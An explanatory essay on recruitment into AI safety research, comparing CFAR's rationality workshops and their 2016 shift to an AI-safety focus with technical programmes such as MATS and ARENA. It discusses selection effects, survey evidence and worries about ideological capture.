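# From rationality workshops to technical training programmes in AI safety recruitment

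## The two approaches and what each assumes

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its core is alignment research, the effort to make such systems pursue what people intend. Technical AI safety organisations employed roughly 300 full-time workers in 2022 and roughly 600 in 2025. Many of the people who run and fund the field think that a lack of capable researchers holds it back.

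In *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2024 talk to a Japanese research network, Kidd roughly estimated the shortage. If making AI safe is as hard as the Apollo programme, the work might need about 90,000 scientists and engineers. The field was growing by 28% a year, and at that rate it would take about twenty years to go from 600 people to 90,000. Kidd cited a forecast that AI would match people across a wide range of tasks by 2031. Kidd did not fully endorse the Apollo comparison, but it explains why such a small field has put so much effort into recruitment.

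Four organisations are central to this history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was among the first to work on AI risk. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. According to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to find a way round this. According to CFAR's *Mission*, Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012. Its main product has been a four- or five-day workshop on reasoning.

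The other two are about a decade younger. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers, began in late 2021 as ML Alignment Theory Scholars (ML is machine learning, the method behind modern AI). The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a four- to five-week course in machine-learning engineering for people who want to do technical AI safety work.

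### Rationality-first recruitment

Rationality-first recruitment means bringing people into AI safety by first teaching them general reasoning skills, in the hope that better reasoning leads them to the problem and then helps them with it. As a chain of steps:

1. A workshop teaches someone to reason better.
2. That person sees that advanced AI could do serious harm.
3. The person chooses to work on the problem.
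4. The person reasons well while working on it.

In *Rationality*, Yudkowsky argued that many causes gain supporters when people learn to reason better, because only someone who reasons slightly better than average will find the case for them convincing. He considered MIRI the extreme example, and after years of slow progress he turned to creating rationalists. CFAR adopted much the same idea as its central goal for 2015, which was to show that it could sometimes improve people's thinking or competence enough for them to do work that was short of talented people.

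Salamon defended the last step in December 2016, when CFAR announced a focus on AI safety. Salamon wrote that the bottleneck was how well people think, alone and together, more than how many of them endorse AI safety. In a public question session three years later, CFAR gave a reason for putting so much weight on reasoning in this field. People can usually rely on received wisdom, or on data and quick feedback, but the further ahead they have to extrapolate, the less they have of either and the more they depend on reasoning. This is a good argument for a field that studies machines nobody has built yet. It is somewhat weaker once researchers have real systems to experiment on, as ARENA's participants do.

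Any of the steps can fail. Reasoning skill may not carry over from the classroom to a person's own decisions. In the comments on Salamon's follow-up post for CFAR, a reader retold a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had discovered the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Kahneman was leading a team writing a school course on judgment, and its members guessed that they would finish in about two years. Then one of them recalled that some 40% of similar teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The reader suggested that if the discoverer of the fallacy could fall for it, expertise about thinking is a poor guarantee of good thinking. Another reader replied that knowing about the error might still make a person less prone to it.

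A different failure is deference, which means adopting a view because a trusted person or group holds it, without checking the reasons. For example, a participant may come home worried about AI because the impressive people at the workshop were worried. This failure is harder to spot because it looks like success to an observer who counts career changes.

The chain is most likely to fail, though, between choosing to work on AI safety and being useful at it. Nothing in the chain teaches anyone to build or test an AI system. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, worried about this when it granted CFAR $1,035,000 in 2016. It wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* that the field needed more people with experience in AI or machine learning, and that CFAR might end up attracting mainly people without it.

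### Direct technical training

Programmes of direct technical training recruit people for AI safety openly and teach the engineering or research skills the work uses. Their chain starts later and ends later:

1. The programme finds people who already care about AI safety and show ability.
2. It teaches them skills, or gives them a mentor and a project.
3. They produce research.
4. An organisation hires them.

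Kidd described the MATS version as turning people who understand the problem into people who can work on it, and said explicitly that MATS does not seek out people who have never heard of the problem. ARENA wants applicants who care about AI safety, and it gives them a coding assessment. As early as 2023, ARENA said its mission was to prepare participants for full-time careers as research engineers in AI safety.

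A training programme therefore relies on others to interest people in alignment first, and has few people to train where nobody has done so. Kidd's Japanese host said after the talk that few people in Japan had a strong interest in alignment, and that the host's organisation was about to start an introductory course for that reason.

The chain is more likely to break at the other end, at hiring. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that safety organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they mostly hire people who need hardly any supervision. A junior researcher can therefore complete every earlier step and still not find a job. MATS chose the organisations itself and reported impressions rather than counts, but it trains junior researchers and so has little reason to invent a shortage of jobs for them.

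Drawing on the same interviews, MATS called research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and set sensible priorities without constant guidance, perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Employers also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. Direct training has no separate step for developing this judgment. It assumes that applicants already have it or learn it from a mentor as they work.

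### Selection and counterfactual effect

Programmes of both kinds often report what their alumni went on to do. MATS, for example, says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This figure doesn't show how much credit the programme deserves, because some of those alumni might have entered the field without it.

Suppose a running club admits only people who can already run ten kilometres in under 45 minutes. A year later its members average 42 minutes, while other runners in the town average 55. Most of that gap is due to selection, since the members were already faster when they joined. The club's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If the same members would have reached 43 minutes by training alone, the club accounts for only one minute of the 13-minute gap. That alternative can't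 be observed, but the club could estimate it by following runners who missed the cut by a few seconds, or by drawing lots for its last places.

When Kidd spoke, MATS had accepted 7% of applicants to its latest round, and those applicants were already interested in the field. Many of them would probably have ended up working in it without MATS. Similarly, CFAR conceded in a draft passage of its 2019 answers that some, though not all, of the researchers MIRI hired after the two organisations' joint workshops would have been hired anyway.

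People occasionally say directly what they think would have happened without a programme. MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". As a founder, he is better placed than most to judge that, but it is still one person's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and MATS chose the quote for a recruitment notice.

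A programme that selects well also helps employers who cannot tell which newcomers are good, even if participants learn nothing from it. Some organisations that MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials for this purpose, and were willing to give up research output to get them.

### Three tests

People disagree about which of the two approaches produces better researchers, which better avoids ideological capture, and which better preserves independent judgment.

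The case that a programme yields good researchers is stronger if its alumni lead their own research, or produce work that others build on, more often than similar people who did not attend. It is weaker if applicants who narrowly missed a place do just as well, or if alumni can work only under close supervision. The need for supervision is hard to judge in the time available, since employers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to show who is truly independent. Paper counts are also hard to compare, because producing papers is part of the purpose of a fellowship but not of a workshop on reasoning.

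Ideological capture happens when a group bends a programme's teaching or selection to spread its views, or an institution bends them to serve its own interests. A lawyer who had attended one of the earliest workshops and criticised CFAR's 2016 announcement described how this could happen without bad faith. In the lawyer's account, staff who think AI risk matters most, and who work and socialise with people who agree, will be tempted to find and teach only methods of reasoning that favour the same conclusion. In direct training, the pressure may come from employers. MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which all have a commercial stake in how people understand and manage the risks of AI.

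Signs of capture would be a hidden purpose, teaching that leaves out the best opposing arguments, or admissions that reward agreement. In the 2016 follow-up, Salamon proposed the standard that CFAR should do nothing that would work less well if people knew the method behind it. If a programme meets this standard and stays on good terms with graduates who conclude that AI safety is not for them, that is evidence against capture. Recruiting openly does not rule out capture, since ARENA's stated preference for applicants who care about AI safety still filters them by opinion.

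Independent judgment is a researcher's ability to assess problems and arguments for themselves and to choose work on that basis. It is a trait of the person, whereas capture is a fault in the programme, and either can exist without the other. A slanted course may produce a stubborn sceptic, and people may leave a fair one repeating whatever their mentor thinks. It is a good sign for a programme if alumni drop a mentor's line of work and can explain why, or criticise the programme in public. It is a bad sign if their opinions change whenever the people around them change their minds. Agreement alone is not evidence of either, because someone who has checked the arguments may well agree.

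People have raised this concern since CFAR began to focus openly on AI. One reader of the 2016 announcement feared that participants would face stronger pressure to accept the community's consensus instead of thinking it through. The lawyer asked how many experts would still be able to accuse CFAR of failure once they had learned to see it as a source of wisdom. The question applies at least as strongly to MATS fellows, whose next job may depend on a mentor's recommendation.

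### A change in weight

The two approaches have overlapped throughout, though the field has changed how much weight it gives each. CFAR ran about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020 and began inviting people again in 2025. It planned two more for January and September 2026, and the ninth ARENA course opened that October.

The two approaches also involve some of the same people. CFAR (2025) claims a significant role in forming the AI safety community, which the newer programmes invite their participants to join. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists MIRI, one of the older institutions, among the organisations that alumni have joined.

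The content of the two approaches also overlaps. In 2019 CFAR spent about half of its staff workshop-days on programmes it ran with MIRI for potential alignment researchers, and these included a good deal of technical material. MATS gives applicants a 20-minute reasoning test that covers probability and numerical literacy, and it welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience if they can show strong reasoning.

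Open Philanthropy's grants show the shift in emphasis from rationality workshops to technical training. *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) describes a grant to CFAR of $1,000,000 over two years, which Open Philanthropy planned to judge mainly by evidence that the workshops had improved people's careers. *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025* (2025) describes a grant of about the same amount to ARENA to train people in machine-learning engineering for technical alignment jobs.

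## 2011 to 2016: reasoning workshops as a way into AI safety

Salamon's search for a way to get people thinking clearly about AI risk soon led to a series of camps. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists an eight-day camp that began on 28 May 2011, with rationality, "awesomeness" and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) in its title. A longer boot camp followed that summer, and three more minicamps followed in 2012. According to Salamon, the organisers were still legally part of MIRI at the first of the 2012 camps. A separate nonprofit, the Feynman Foundation, had existed since July 2011 and took the name CFAR in July 2012.

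### The argument for teaching people to think

MIRI's staff could have put the same effort into publicising the risk. Salamon (2016), in *Why CFAR's Mission?*, explained why it seemed better to teach reasoning. The argument has five premises:

1. The world has more people willing to make sacrifices for its biggest problems than people who know what to do about them.
2. The more ambitious and confusing a problem is, the more accurate beliefs matter for solving it.
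3. AI risk is among the most important problems, and it is very confusing.
4. People can learn to think more accurately.
5. Too few people already think well enough, so recruiting them will not be sufficient.

It follows that someone should train the people most likely to affect the outcome.

Salamon used floor-sweeping to explain why confusing problems call for accurate beliefs. Someone with one floor to sweep should hire an experienced sweeper, and someone with 250 should hire an energetic person who notices what works. Sweeping 10^25 floors would require a wholly new method, and inventing one probably takes an accurate picture of the world. One reader agreed that such a problem needs new ideas but asked how rationality training would produce them.

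The claim that people can learn to think more accurately rests partly on analogy. Mathematics students acquire a maturity that goes beyond the theorems they know, and programmers find their eighth language much easier to learn than their first. Salamon also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose training seemed to improve people's forecasts. But mathematicians, programmers and forecasters all find out when they are wrong, and the first two practise for years. People thinking about future AI had little such feedback, which was the reason CFAR gave for relying on reasoning. When another reader asked for examples of real problems that CFAR's students had solved by thinking better, Salamon answered that some were running start-ups or doing research, but that they had not yet made any notable discoveries.

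The premise about a shortage is the weakest. Salamon inferred the shortage from how few people were working effectively on problems like AI risk, on the assumption that people with enough reasoning ability, competence and concern for the world would be doing so. A reader objected that having a large effect also takes luck and a talent for persuasion. Some excellent thinkers may also have looked at AI risk and decided that other problems matter more, yet Salamon's inference implies that they lack reasoning ability, competence or concern. The inference can therefore convince only people who already accept the case for AI risk, and an organisation that relies on it may start to treat agreement as a sign of good thinking.

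An older idea of Yudkowsky's also linked the teaching of rationality to a cause. In *Something to Protect*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that rationalists must value something more than rationality itself, because otherwise they cannot discover that their idea of rationality is wrong. Someone who thinks that being rational means preferring certainty would rather save 400 people for sure than take a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody, although the gamble saves 450 on average. Pride in being rational will not correct the mistake. But if the person's daughter is one of the 500, she has an 80% chance of surviving under the safe option and a 90% chance under the gamble, which gives the parent a strong reason to compare the odds.

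Yudkowsky's *Something to Protect* argues that people who learn to do such sums may come to recognise a drastically important cause, and should then use their rationality to serve it, rather than pick a good cause as a hobby. When a reader asked what Yudkowsky was protecting, he replied that naming it would have turned an essay on rationality into propaganda. Another reader thought the idea was terrible, arguing that anyone who values something above rationality will abandon rationality when the two conflict. The essay rules out deliberately believing a useful falsehood, but not the less deliberate bias that worried the lawyer who criticised CFAR's 2016 announcement.

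### What happened at a workshop

CFAR's standard workshop lasted four days, and participants lived on site. Most workshops had around 32 participants, though early ones had about 25 and a few had as many as 60. CFAR ran seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015. The Gulf Times column *Can you make your own happiness* put the price at £2,700, or roughly $4,000, and CFAR offered some people financial aid.

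CFAR had tried one-hour and three-hour classes, and day events for commuters, before settling on this format. According to Salamon, participants at residential events were far more likely to give high marks when asked if they were glad they had come. These marks are a poor measure of whether participants learned to reason. Conversations also became more honest as the days passed, and people began to question careers they had felt stuck in. One reader pointed out that people learn better from practice spread over time than from crash courses. Salamon replied that this matters more for memorising facts than for learning a way of thinking, and that CFAR followed up with emails, group calls and one-to-one sessions.

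The workshops taught named techniques, which Salamon later criticised. One was goal factoring, in which a person works out which goals an activity serves. Someone tired of a weekly Spanish class, for example, lists what it gives them, such as better Spanish and an evening with a friend, and what they dislike about it. They then imagine getting all of those benefits another way. If they still feel reluctant to give up the class, the list is probably missing something, perhaps that they enjoy being the best student. Once the list seems complete, they look for an easier or more pleasant way to meet each goal, and imagine living with the new plan before they adopt it.

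Goal factoring could affect a career decision. CFAR (2017), a set of alumni case studies, describes Benya Fallenstein, who had collaborated on research with MIRI while at the University of Vienna but was very hesitant to work for MIRI full-time. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, Fallenstein discussed the decision with a CFAR staff member, partly by goal factoring, and worked out why leaving a PhD programme felt so bad. The drawbacks turned out to be fixable, and Fallenstein became MIRI's first major research hire after it decided to concentrate on technical work.

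Trigger-action plans are CFAR's version of what psychologists call implementation intentions. The person picks something they want to do more reliably, a specific event that will occur at the right moment, and a small action to take when it does. "Prepare better for meetings" fails because it has no trigger, so the person might instead plan, "When I sit down in the meeting room, I will write down one question." They rehearse the plan by vividly imagining the chair, the notebook and the writing several times. If they still forget, they look for a more noticeable trigger.

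Double crux is a method for two people who disagree, and it arrived later than the other two. CFAR called it one of its newer concepts and said that its execution was still changing, while a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien, in *Double Crux*, describes its own status as preliminary and tentative. A crux is a belief that would change someone's mind about the main question if it turned out to be false. Suppose Ana wants the town to close its high street to cars and Ben does not:

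1. They agree to look for the truth together instead of trying to win.
2. They make the disagreement specific: should the council close the street on Saturdays next year?
3. Each looks for their own cruxes. Ana would drop the idea if shops lost customers. Ben would support it if they did not.
4. They have found a double crux, because they disagree about what would happen to the shops and either would switch sides on learning the answer.
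5. Each imagines being wrong about the shops and checks that they really would change their mind.
6. They look for evidence, for instance from towns that have closed similar streets, and start again if another disagreement appears.

CFAR staff also used the method on conflicts within one person, such as wanting to be punctual and always arriving late.

### How much AI safety participants saw

Salamon later recalled that the 2012 minicamps included a class or two on AI safety, and that CFAR then dropped the subject from its official programme. AI safety remained a substantial motive for Salamon, though apparently not for Galef and some others. Partly because of it, Salamon tried to keep control of the organisation, and had AI in mind when choosing whom to admit. Salamon also wanted the curriculum to cover Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, because it seemed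 to help people follow the argument about AI risk. One reader replied that a short story about postage stamps had been enough to convince them when they knew nothing about Bayes.

Participants in those years therefore heard very little about AI safety in class, and could not easily tell how much it had influenced who else attended. The lessons on probability were useful regardless of anyone's views on AI, so the purpose behind them did limited harm. Admissions are more troubling, because the other participants are part of what a residential workshop offers, and applicants did not know that one of the organisers was choosing them with AI in mind.

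CFAR became more open about its interest in AI safety towards the end of the period. In 2015 it began running specialised AI safety programmes, but kept AI out of its main workshops. In January 2016 Salamon wrote publicly that CFAR was focusing partly on filling gaps in AI safety, and that it should help people think without promoting predetermined answers. That December, CFAR announced AI safety as its focus.

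### The 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program

MIRI hired CFAR to run the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) from 7 to 26 July 2015, covering the costs and paying CFAR another $85,000. This was CFAR's best chance to show that it could prepare people for a particular kind of work. The programme combined CFAR's classes with MIRI's research problems, and its stated aim was to find and develop mathematicians who might do alignment research.

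CFAR had to write a lot of new material for it. CFAR's staff thought the teaching improved because it was aimed at a real problem, much as Yudkowsky had predicted. The fellows, who were themselves trying to describe how minds work, also kept pressing the instructors to say precisely what they meant.

The programme's best-known recruit was Scott Garrabrant, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles. Garrabrant had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems and, with a year of the PhD left, was choosing between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. CFAR reported that Garrabrant chose MIRI as a result of the programme, finished the PhD in five months and started in December 2015. At MIRI, Garrabrant was mainly responsible for the work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or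 disproved them. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, considered it the institute's most important result in five years.

Garrabrant guessed that without CFAR, the most likely outcome was joining MIRI half a year later, though taking the postdoctoral job was also possible. So the programme may have brought MIRI an excellent researcher six months early, with some chance that Garrabrant would otherwise not have joined at all. Garrabrant attributed the change to being around people who made MIRI seem exciting and encouraged finishing the degree early. They helped someone who already understood the problem make a decision, which is a more modest achievement than persuading someone new to the problem to enter the field.

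Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic who also attended the 2015 programme, had expected to need several more years of study before contributing to AI safety. Benson-Tilsen left the three-week programme convinced that there was no need to wait for permission, and later assisted with Garrabrant's research.

### What alumni reported after a year

CFAR also tried to measure the effects of its ordinary workshops. For *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys asked everyone who attended a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 to fill in a survey about a week beforehand and another about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 (69%) took the second. Their average age was just under 27.

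Keys, who worked for CFAR, reported the changes as effect sizes, written *d*. To get one, he took the average score after the workshop, subtracted the average score before it, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the earlier scores, a measure of how widely people differed to begin with. An effect of 0.3 would move a person from the middle of the original group to about its 62nd percentile. These are some of the results, with positive numbers standing for improvement:

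| What the survey measured | Effect size (*d*) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
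| Belief in one's ability to solve problems | 0.16 | Yes |
| Solving a reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 | No |
| Hours worked | -0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved by a statistically significant amount, far more than chance would produce. The changes were not large. A reader in *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* noted that effects between 0.2 and 0.5 count as small by a common convention in psychology.

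The results provide the least evidence about reasoning, the skill on which the whole approach depends. Keys tested for four reasoning errors, but gave each question to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody would answer it twice. That left too few answers to detect three of the errors in this group. The fourth test was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. The share who answered correctly was 34% before the workshop and 43% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Keys did not focus on whether participants' beliefs became more accurate or whether they had more effect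 on the world.

Nearly all the improvements were self-reported. Self-reports are good evidence of how satisfied people feel, but weaker evidence of how they behave, particularly after a course that has told them how they ought to behave. Keys advised readers to put less trust in the answers about planning for obstacles and about helpful emotions, because the workshop had probably taught people which answers were desirable. The two largest effects in the study were on these questions.

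The study also had no control group of similar people who did not attend. CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to come and then keep them out for a year, and Keys preferred a larger sample. He did look for signs that participants would have improved anyway. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 a year at that age, much less than the 0.24 he found. If participants were simply getting better with time, those who took the second survey after a longer gap should have improved more than the others, but they had not. He also calculated that if everyone who did not reply had stayed the same, the true effects would be 69% of the reported ones.

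These checks make ordinary ageing an unlikely explanation. They do less to rule out the possibility that people sign up for a self-improvement workshop when their lives are going badly and then recover on their own. Keys asked five CFAR staff members whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point, and their guesses averaged close to neutral. A reader suggested a comparison with applicants who could not attend because of scheduling conflicts. This would have been more informative, but Keys thought there would be too few of them.

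CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, which also found gains in emotional stability and in people's belief that they could solve problems. But CFAR had not published the full results by the time the later study came out. A member of the control group complained about this, and Keys agreed it was a mistake.

Some participants described benefits that match the survey. Kuhn (2014) reported a year after attending the May 2013 workshop that its advice on getting organised meant he hardly ever forgot appointments or left important tasks to the last minute. Another former student commented on Salamon's 2016 essay that almost all of CFAR's useful lessons had been about getting things done, and hardly any about forming true beliefs. The study gives some support to the view that workshops helped people run their lives, but almost none to the view that they improved people's judgement on hard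 questions.

### A funder's bet on recruitment

In July 2016 Open Philanthropy granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, even though it thought CFAR's management and operations fell below its usual standards. It made the grant mainly because CFAR had already had some success in attracting and developing talented people for causes favoured by effective altruists, particularly AI risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy was interested in the workshops mainly because they brought people into the movement or strengthened their ties to it.

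Most of Open Philanthropy's grant to CFAR, $720,000, was for organisational improvements such as higher salaries and staff to run operations. Another $100,000 paid for workshop scholarships, $95,000 for half the cost of a new employee, and $120,000 for EuroSPARC, an eight-day summer programme in Europe for mathematically gifted high-school students. Open Philanthropy wanted CFAR to document how it had changed its alumni's career plans. It also planned to ask whether AI safety groups had hired anyone because of CFAR, but did not make better reasoning a condition of renewing the grant.

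Open Philanthropy cited MSFP as an example of successful recruitment. When it decided on the grant, it guessed that finding more researchers for MIRI might be quite valuable. By the time it published its reasons, it had evaluated MIRI's research and substantially lowered its estimate of that value, though it was still very uncertain. A programme can succeed at recruiting people and still achieve little if the work it recruits them for is unimportant.

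### The case studies of January 2017

CFAR published its case studies half a year after the grant. They contain individual accounts of 13 alumni and histories of three organisations, and in them CFAR tries to assess what would have happened without it.

Soares estimated that 5 to 10% of MIRI's total research output was due to CFAR making MIRI's staff more effective. MIRI had six research fellows at the time, so this amounts to roughly a third to three-fifths of one fellow's work. The estimate excludes CFAR's effect on recruitment, which Soares thought mattered a good deal between 2013 and 2016. MIRI was so short of suitable people in those years that if one researcher had not joined, it would probably not have found someone else to fill the place.

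Patrick LaVictoire attended a workshop in 2012 and joined MIRI in 2015. LaVictoire guessed that CFAR's existence had raised the chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, but added that the guess might not be well calibrated. Jessica Taylor had planned to do machine-learning research at Google before attending a workshop in January 2015, and joined MIRI that August. Taylor estimated a 10% to 50% chance of never joining without CFAR.

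The two estimates are closer than they look. If LaVictoire's figures are right and CFAR never put him off joining MIRI, then CFAR accounts for half of the 60%. Given that he did join, there is a 50% chance that he would not have done so without CFAR, which is the top of Taylor's range. By their own estimates, each of them was at least as likely as not to have joined MIRI anyway.

All these numbers are people's guesses about what would have happened without CFAR. The alumni had friends at CFAR and reasons to be grateful to it, and Soares ran an organisation that had paid for its services. But they also knew their own plans and doubts better than anyone else, so their estimates deserve some weight, especially where people conceded that CFAR had made only a modest difference.

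The cases do not show how often CFAR had such an effect, because CFAR chose alumni who were already doing relevant work. It counted 909 workshop alumni in July 2017, and beyond the thirteen success stories, its workshops could have changed hundreds of other careers or almost none. CFAR also did not look for people whom it had distracted from something more useful.

Hand-picked cases are better for learning how an effect comes about, and many of the cases here follow the same pattern. Most of the people who went to MIRI already cared about AI safety or knew people there before CFAR taught them anything. Victoria Krakovna's case is closer to what rationality-first recruitment was supposed to achieve. She had given little thought to AI safety before attending the 2011 camp, then helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, and later joined DeepMind's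 safety team. But she came to take the risk from AI more seriously partly through conversations with rationalists in Boston, some of whom she had met at the camp.

Four of the Future of Life Institute's five founders were CFAR alumni. In January 2015 the institute held a conference for leading AI researchers and people working on safety, which led to a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for safety research. Krakovna guessed that the institute would probably not have existed in the same form without the rationality community, although some of its founders would most likely have started another project to reduce existential risk.

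Two alumni estimated how much they owed to CFAR itself and how much to the community around it. Ben Hoffman, who wrote about AI risk, credited CFAR directly with about 20% of the changes in thinking that had led to that work, and the wider rationality community with another 40%. Stephanie Zolayvar, who had left Google to work on a platform for discussing complex subjects, credited CFAR's programmes with a third of her progress towards being able to do important work, and everything else going on among rationalists and effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area with the other two-thirds.

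## 2016 to 2020: workshops aimed openly at AI safety

CFAR published those case studies a month after changing its stated purpose. On 3 December 2016, Salamon announced on the community blog LessWrong that CFAR would focus on AI safety. Salamon wanted outsiders to see what CFAR was doing and why, and compared this effort to an earlier reform of MIRI, which had replaced chaos with a structure that people could follow.

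### The December 2016 announcement

Salamon's claim that poor thinking holds AI safety back more than a shortage of supporters does applied to groups as well as individuals. CFAR aimed to improve the habits and relationships that let the fairly small number of people working on existential risk reason together. It saw little value in persuading people that AI is dangerous if they had not followed the argument. Salamon wrote that making AI safe is a research problem, and that nobody yet held opinions that others could simply copy to solve it.

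CFAR looked for a highly competent group that already had the problem under control, but found none. So it focused on people in AI and machine learning who cared about the risk, effective altruists who were choosing careers, and rationality enthusiasts who wanted to work out how people think successfully about confusing subjects. Salamon defended this choice by asking whether you would rather reason badly yourself or be killed by a scientist or policy-maker who reasons badly.

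The announcement called the plan "Brier boosting", in contrast to "signal boosting", which means getting others to adopt and repeat your opinions. A Brier score measures how accurate a prediction was. For a single event, it is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

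Jonah Sinick, a reader, pointed out that lower Brier scores are better, so forecasters should want to reduce theirs, not boost them. The score also hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens, the second has made a far worse mistake. Yet their scores differ by only 0.02, while forecasts of 50% and 40% would have differed by 0.11. Sinick preferred the logarithmic score, which is −ln p for an event that happens. Under that score, the first pair differ by 9.2 and the second by 0.2. Disagreements about AI risk are sometimes about whether the chance of a catastrophe is small or negligible, and whoever was right would get only a slightly better Brier score.

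Alyssa Vance thought CFAR was neglecting a different ability, coming up with ideas. A friend of Vance's had once proposed founding a country in Antarctica by melting the ice with nuclear power plants. Vance thought this was a stupid idea, but about six months later the same friend thought of a profitable business and started it. Few people around CFAR seemed to practise having ideas of that kind. The worry is reasonable for a school for researchers, because someone has to think of a hypothesis before anyone can estimate how likely it is.

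The change was smaller in practice than it sounded. When a reader asked about workshops for the general public, Salamon replied that they would continue for the time being, with about as much development work as before. CFAR valued an independent community of people interested in rationality, and it still needed the fees. Salamon had added a note saying that CFAR's aim was "explicitly AI Safety" but that some workshops would explore reasoning more freely, and deleted it after a reader objected to the framing. One person misread the comma in the post's title, "CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety", as a colon until they saw the comments.

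In the discussion-platform post *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Zolayvar (2016) claimed that CFAR had revised its mission to focus partly on AI safety. Salamon replied that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but found this purpose hard to put into words and asked for help saying it clearly. A drug company might have a similar purpose in paying biologists to follow their curiosity. It expects medicines to come of their work eventually, and it may get fewer if it tells them which results it wants.

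### The dispute over cause neutrality

Many supporters had valued CFAR for being cause-neutral, meaning that it taught reasoning without steering people towards any particular problem. Some effective altruists use the same term for comparing causes impartially by how much good each would do, which can lead someone to focus on a single cause. CFAR's staff could therefore believe they had chosen AI safety impartially and still have given up the neutrality that mattered to their students.

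The lawyer who feared that CFAR would keep only the methods of reasoning that favoured its cause also expected it to miss good methods. The people who care most about AI may think alike, and a school that works only with them can learn only from them. The lawyer also worried that outsiders would find progress on AI risk much harder to judge than progress on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Anyone can look up the global temperature, and a campaign against proliferation that has secured no warheads in ten years has plainly failed.

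The lawyer did not mind seminars for AI researchers, and assumed that CFAR already devoted about half its effort to them. But the lawyer objected to CFAR devoting all its effort to them, and guessed that it would then lose so many useful techniques that the risk from AI would increase.

One defender of the change answered that counting seminars missed the main benefit. If everyone in a group is committed to AI safety and knows that the others are too, they can make plans that rely on one another. An organisation that presents itself as neutral gives up that assurance. This advantage is real, but the defender did not mention that relying on everyone's commitment also gives a member who begins to doubt the cause a strong reason to keep quiet.

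The reader who feared more pressure to accept the community's consensus thought AI safety was important, and suggested two organisations. A new one could work on reasoning about AI while CFAR continued with reasoning in general, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Otherwise people might suspect a hidden agenda even in workshops that had none. Salamon doubted there was enough money or staff for this. Galef, however, was about to start a small spin-off called Convergence, which would take no position on AI. It would arrange double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in fields such as technology and academia.

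Some supporters' reactions suggest that neutrality had affected who attended and who donated. One person who had enjoyed a workshop that May was very sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI, and had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. The lawyer expected to stop donating. Another donor had already given less because CFAR seemed biased in the causes it promoted, and would now give nothing. Others approved, and one was relieved that CFAR would be open about its goals.

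Salamon answered the critics within days with a follow-up in which CFAR promised to give students all the information they would want from their own point of view, even if the staff thought some of it misleading. CFAR would also introduce them to skilled thinkers of any opinion and let their arguments develop in whichever direction they led.

A reader explained the first of these promises with an example. Bob, a libertarian, asks Alice, who believes in a strong welfare state, what she knows about some policy. Alice will be tempted to give him only the evidence for her own view, but she could instead tell him everything relevant she knows, or whatever someone with his assumptions would find credible. CFAR replied that it would seriously try to do better than giving one side, but that it would not give every use of rationality equal attention because it was too small to pursue them all well.

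These promises protect a student who is talking to an instructor. They do less to address the lawyer's concern about which methods CFAR would discover, because even fair instructors cannot teach a technique that nobody at CFAR has thought of.

Another reader proposed a thought experiment to address this. Two identical teams separate, one to work on AI safety and the other on general rationality, and after two years each writes a curriculum for the other. If the AI team wrote the better general curriculum, the lawyer would be wrong. CFAR had far too few staff to try this, so both sides were guessing.

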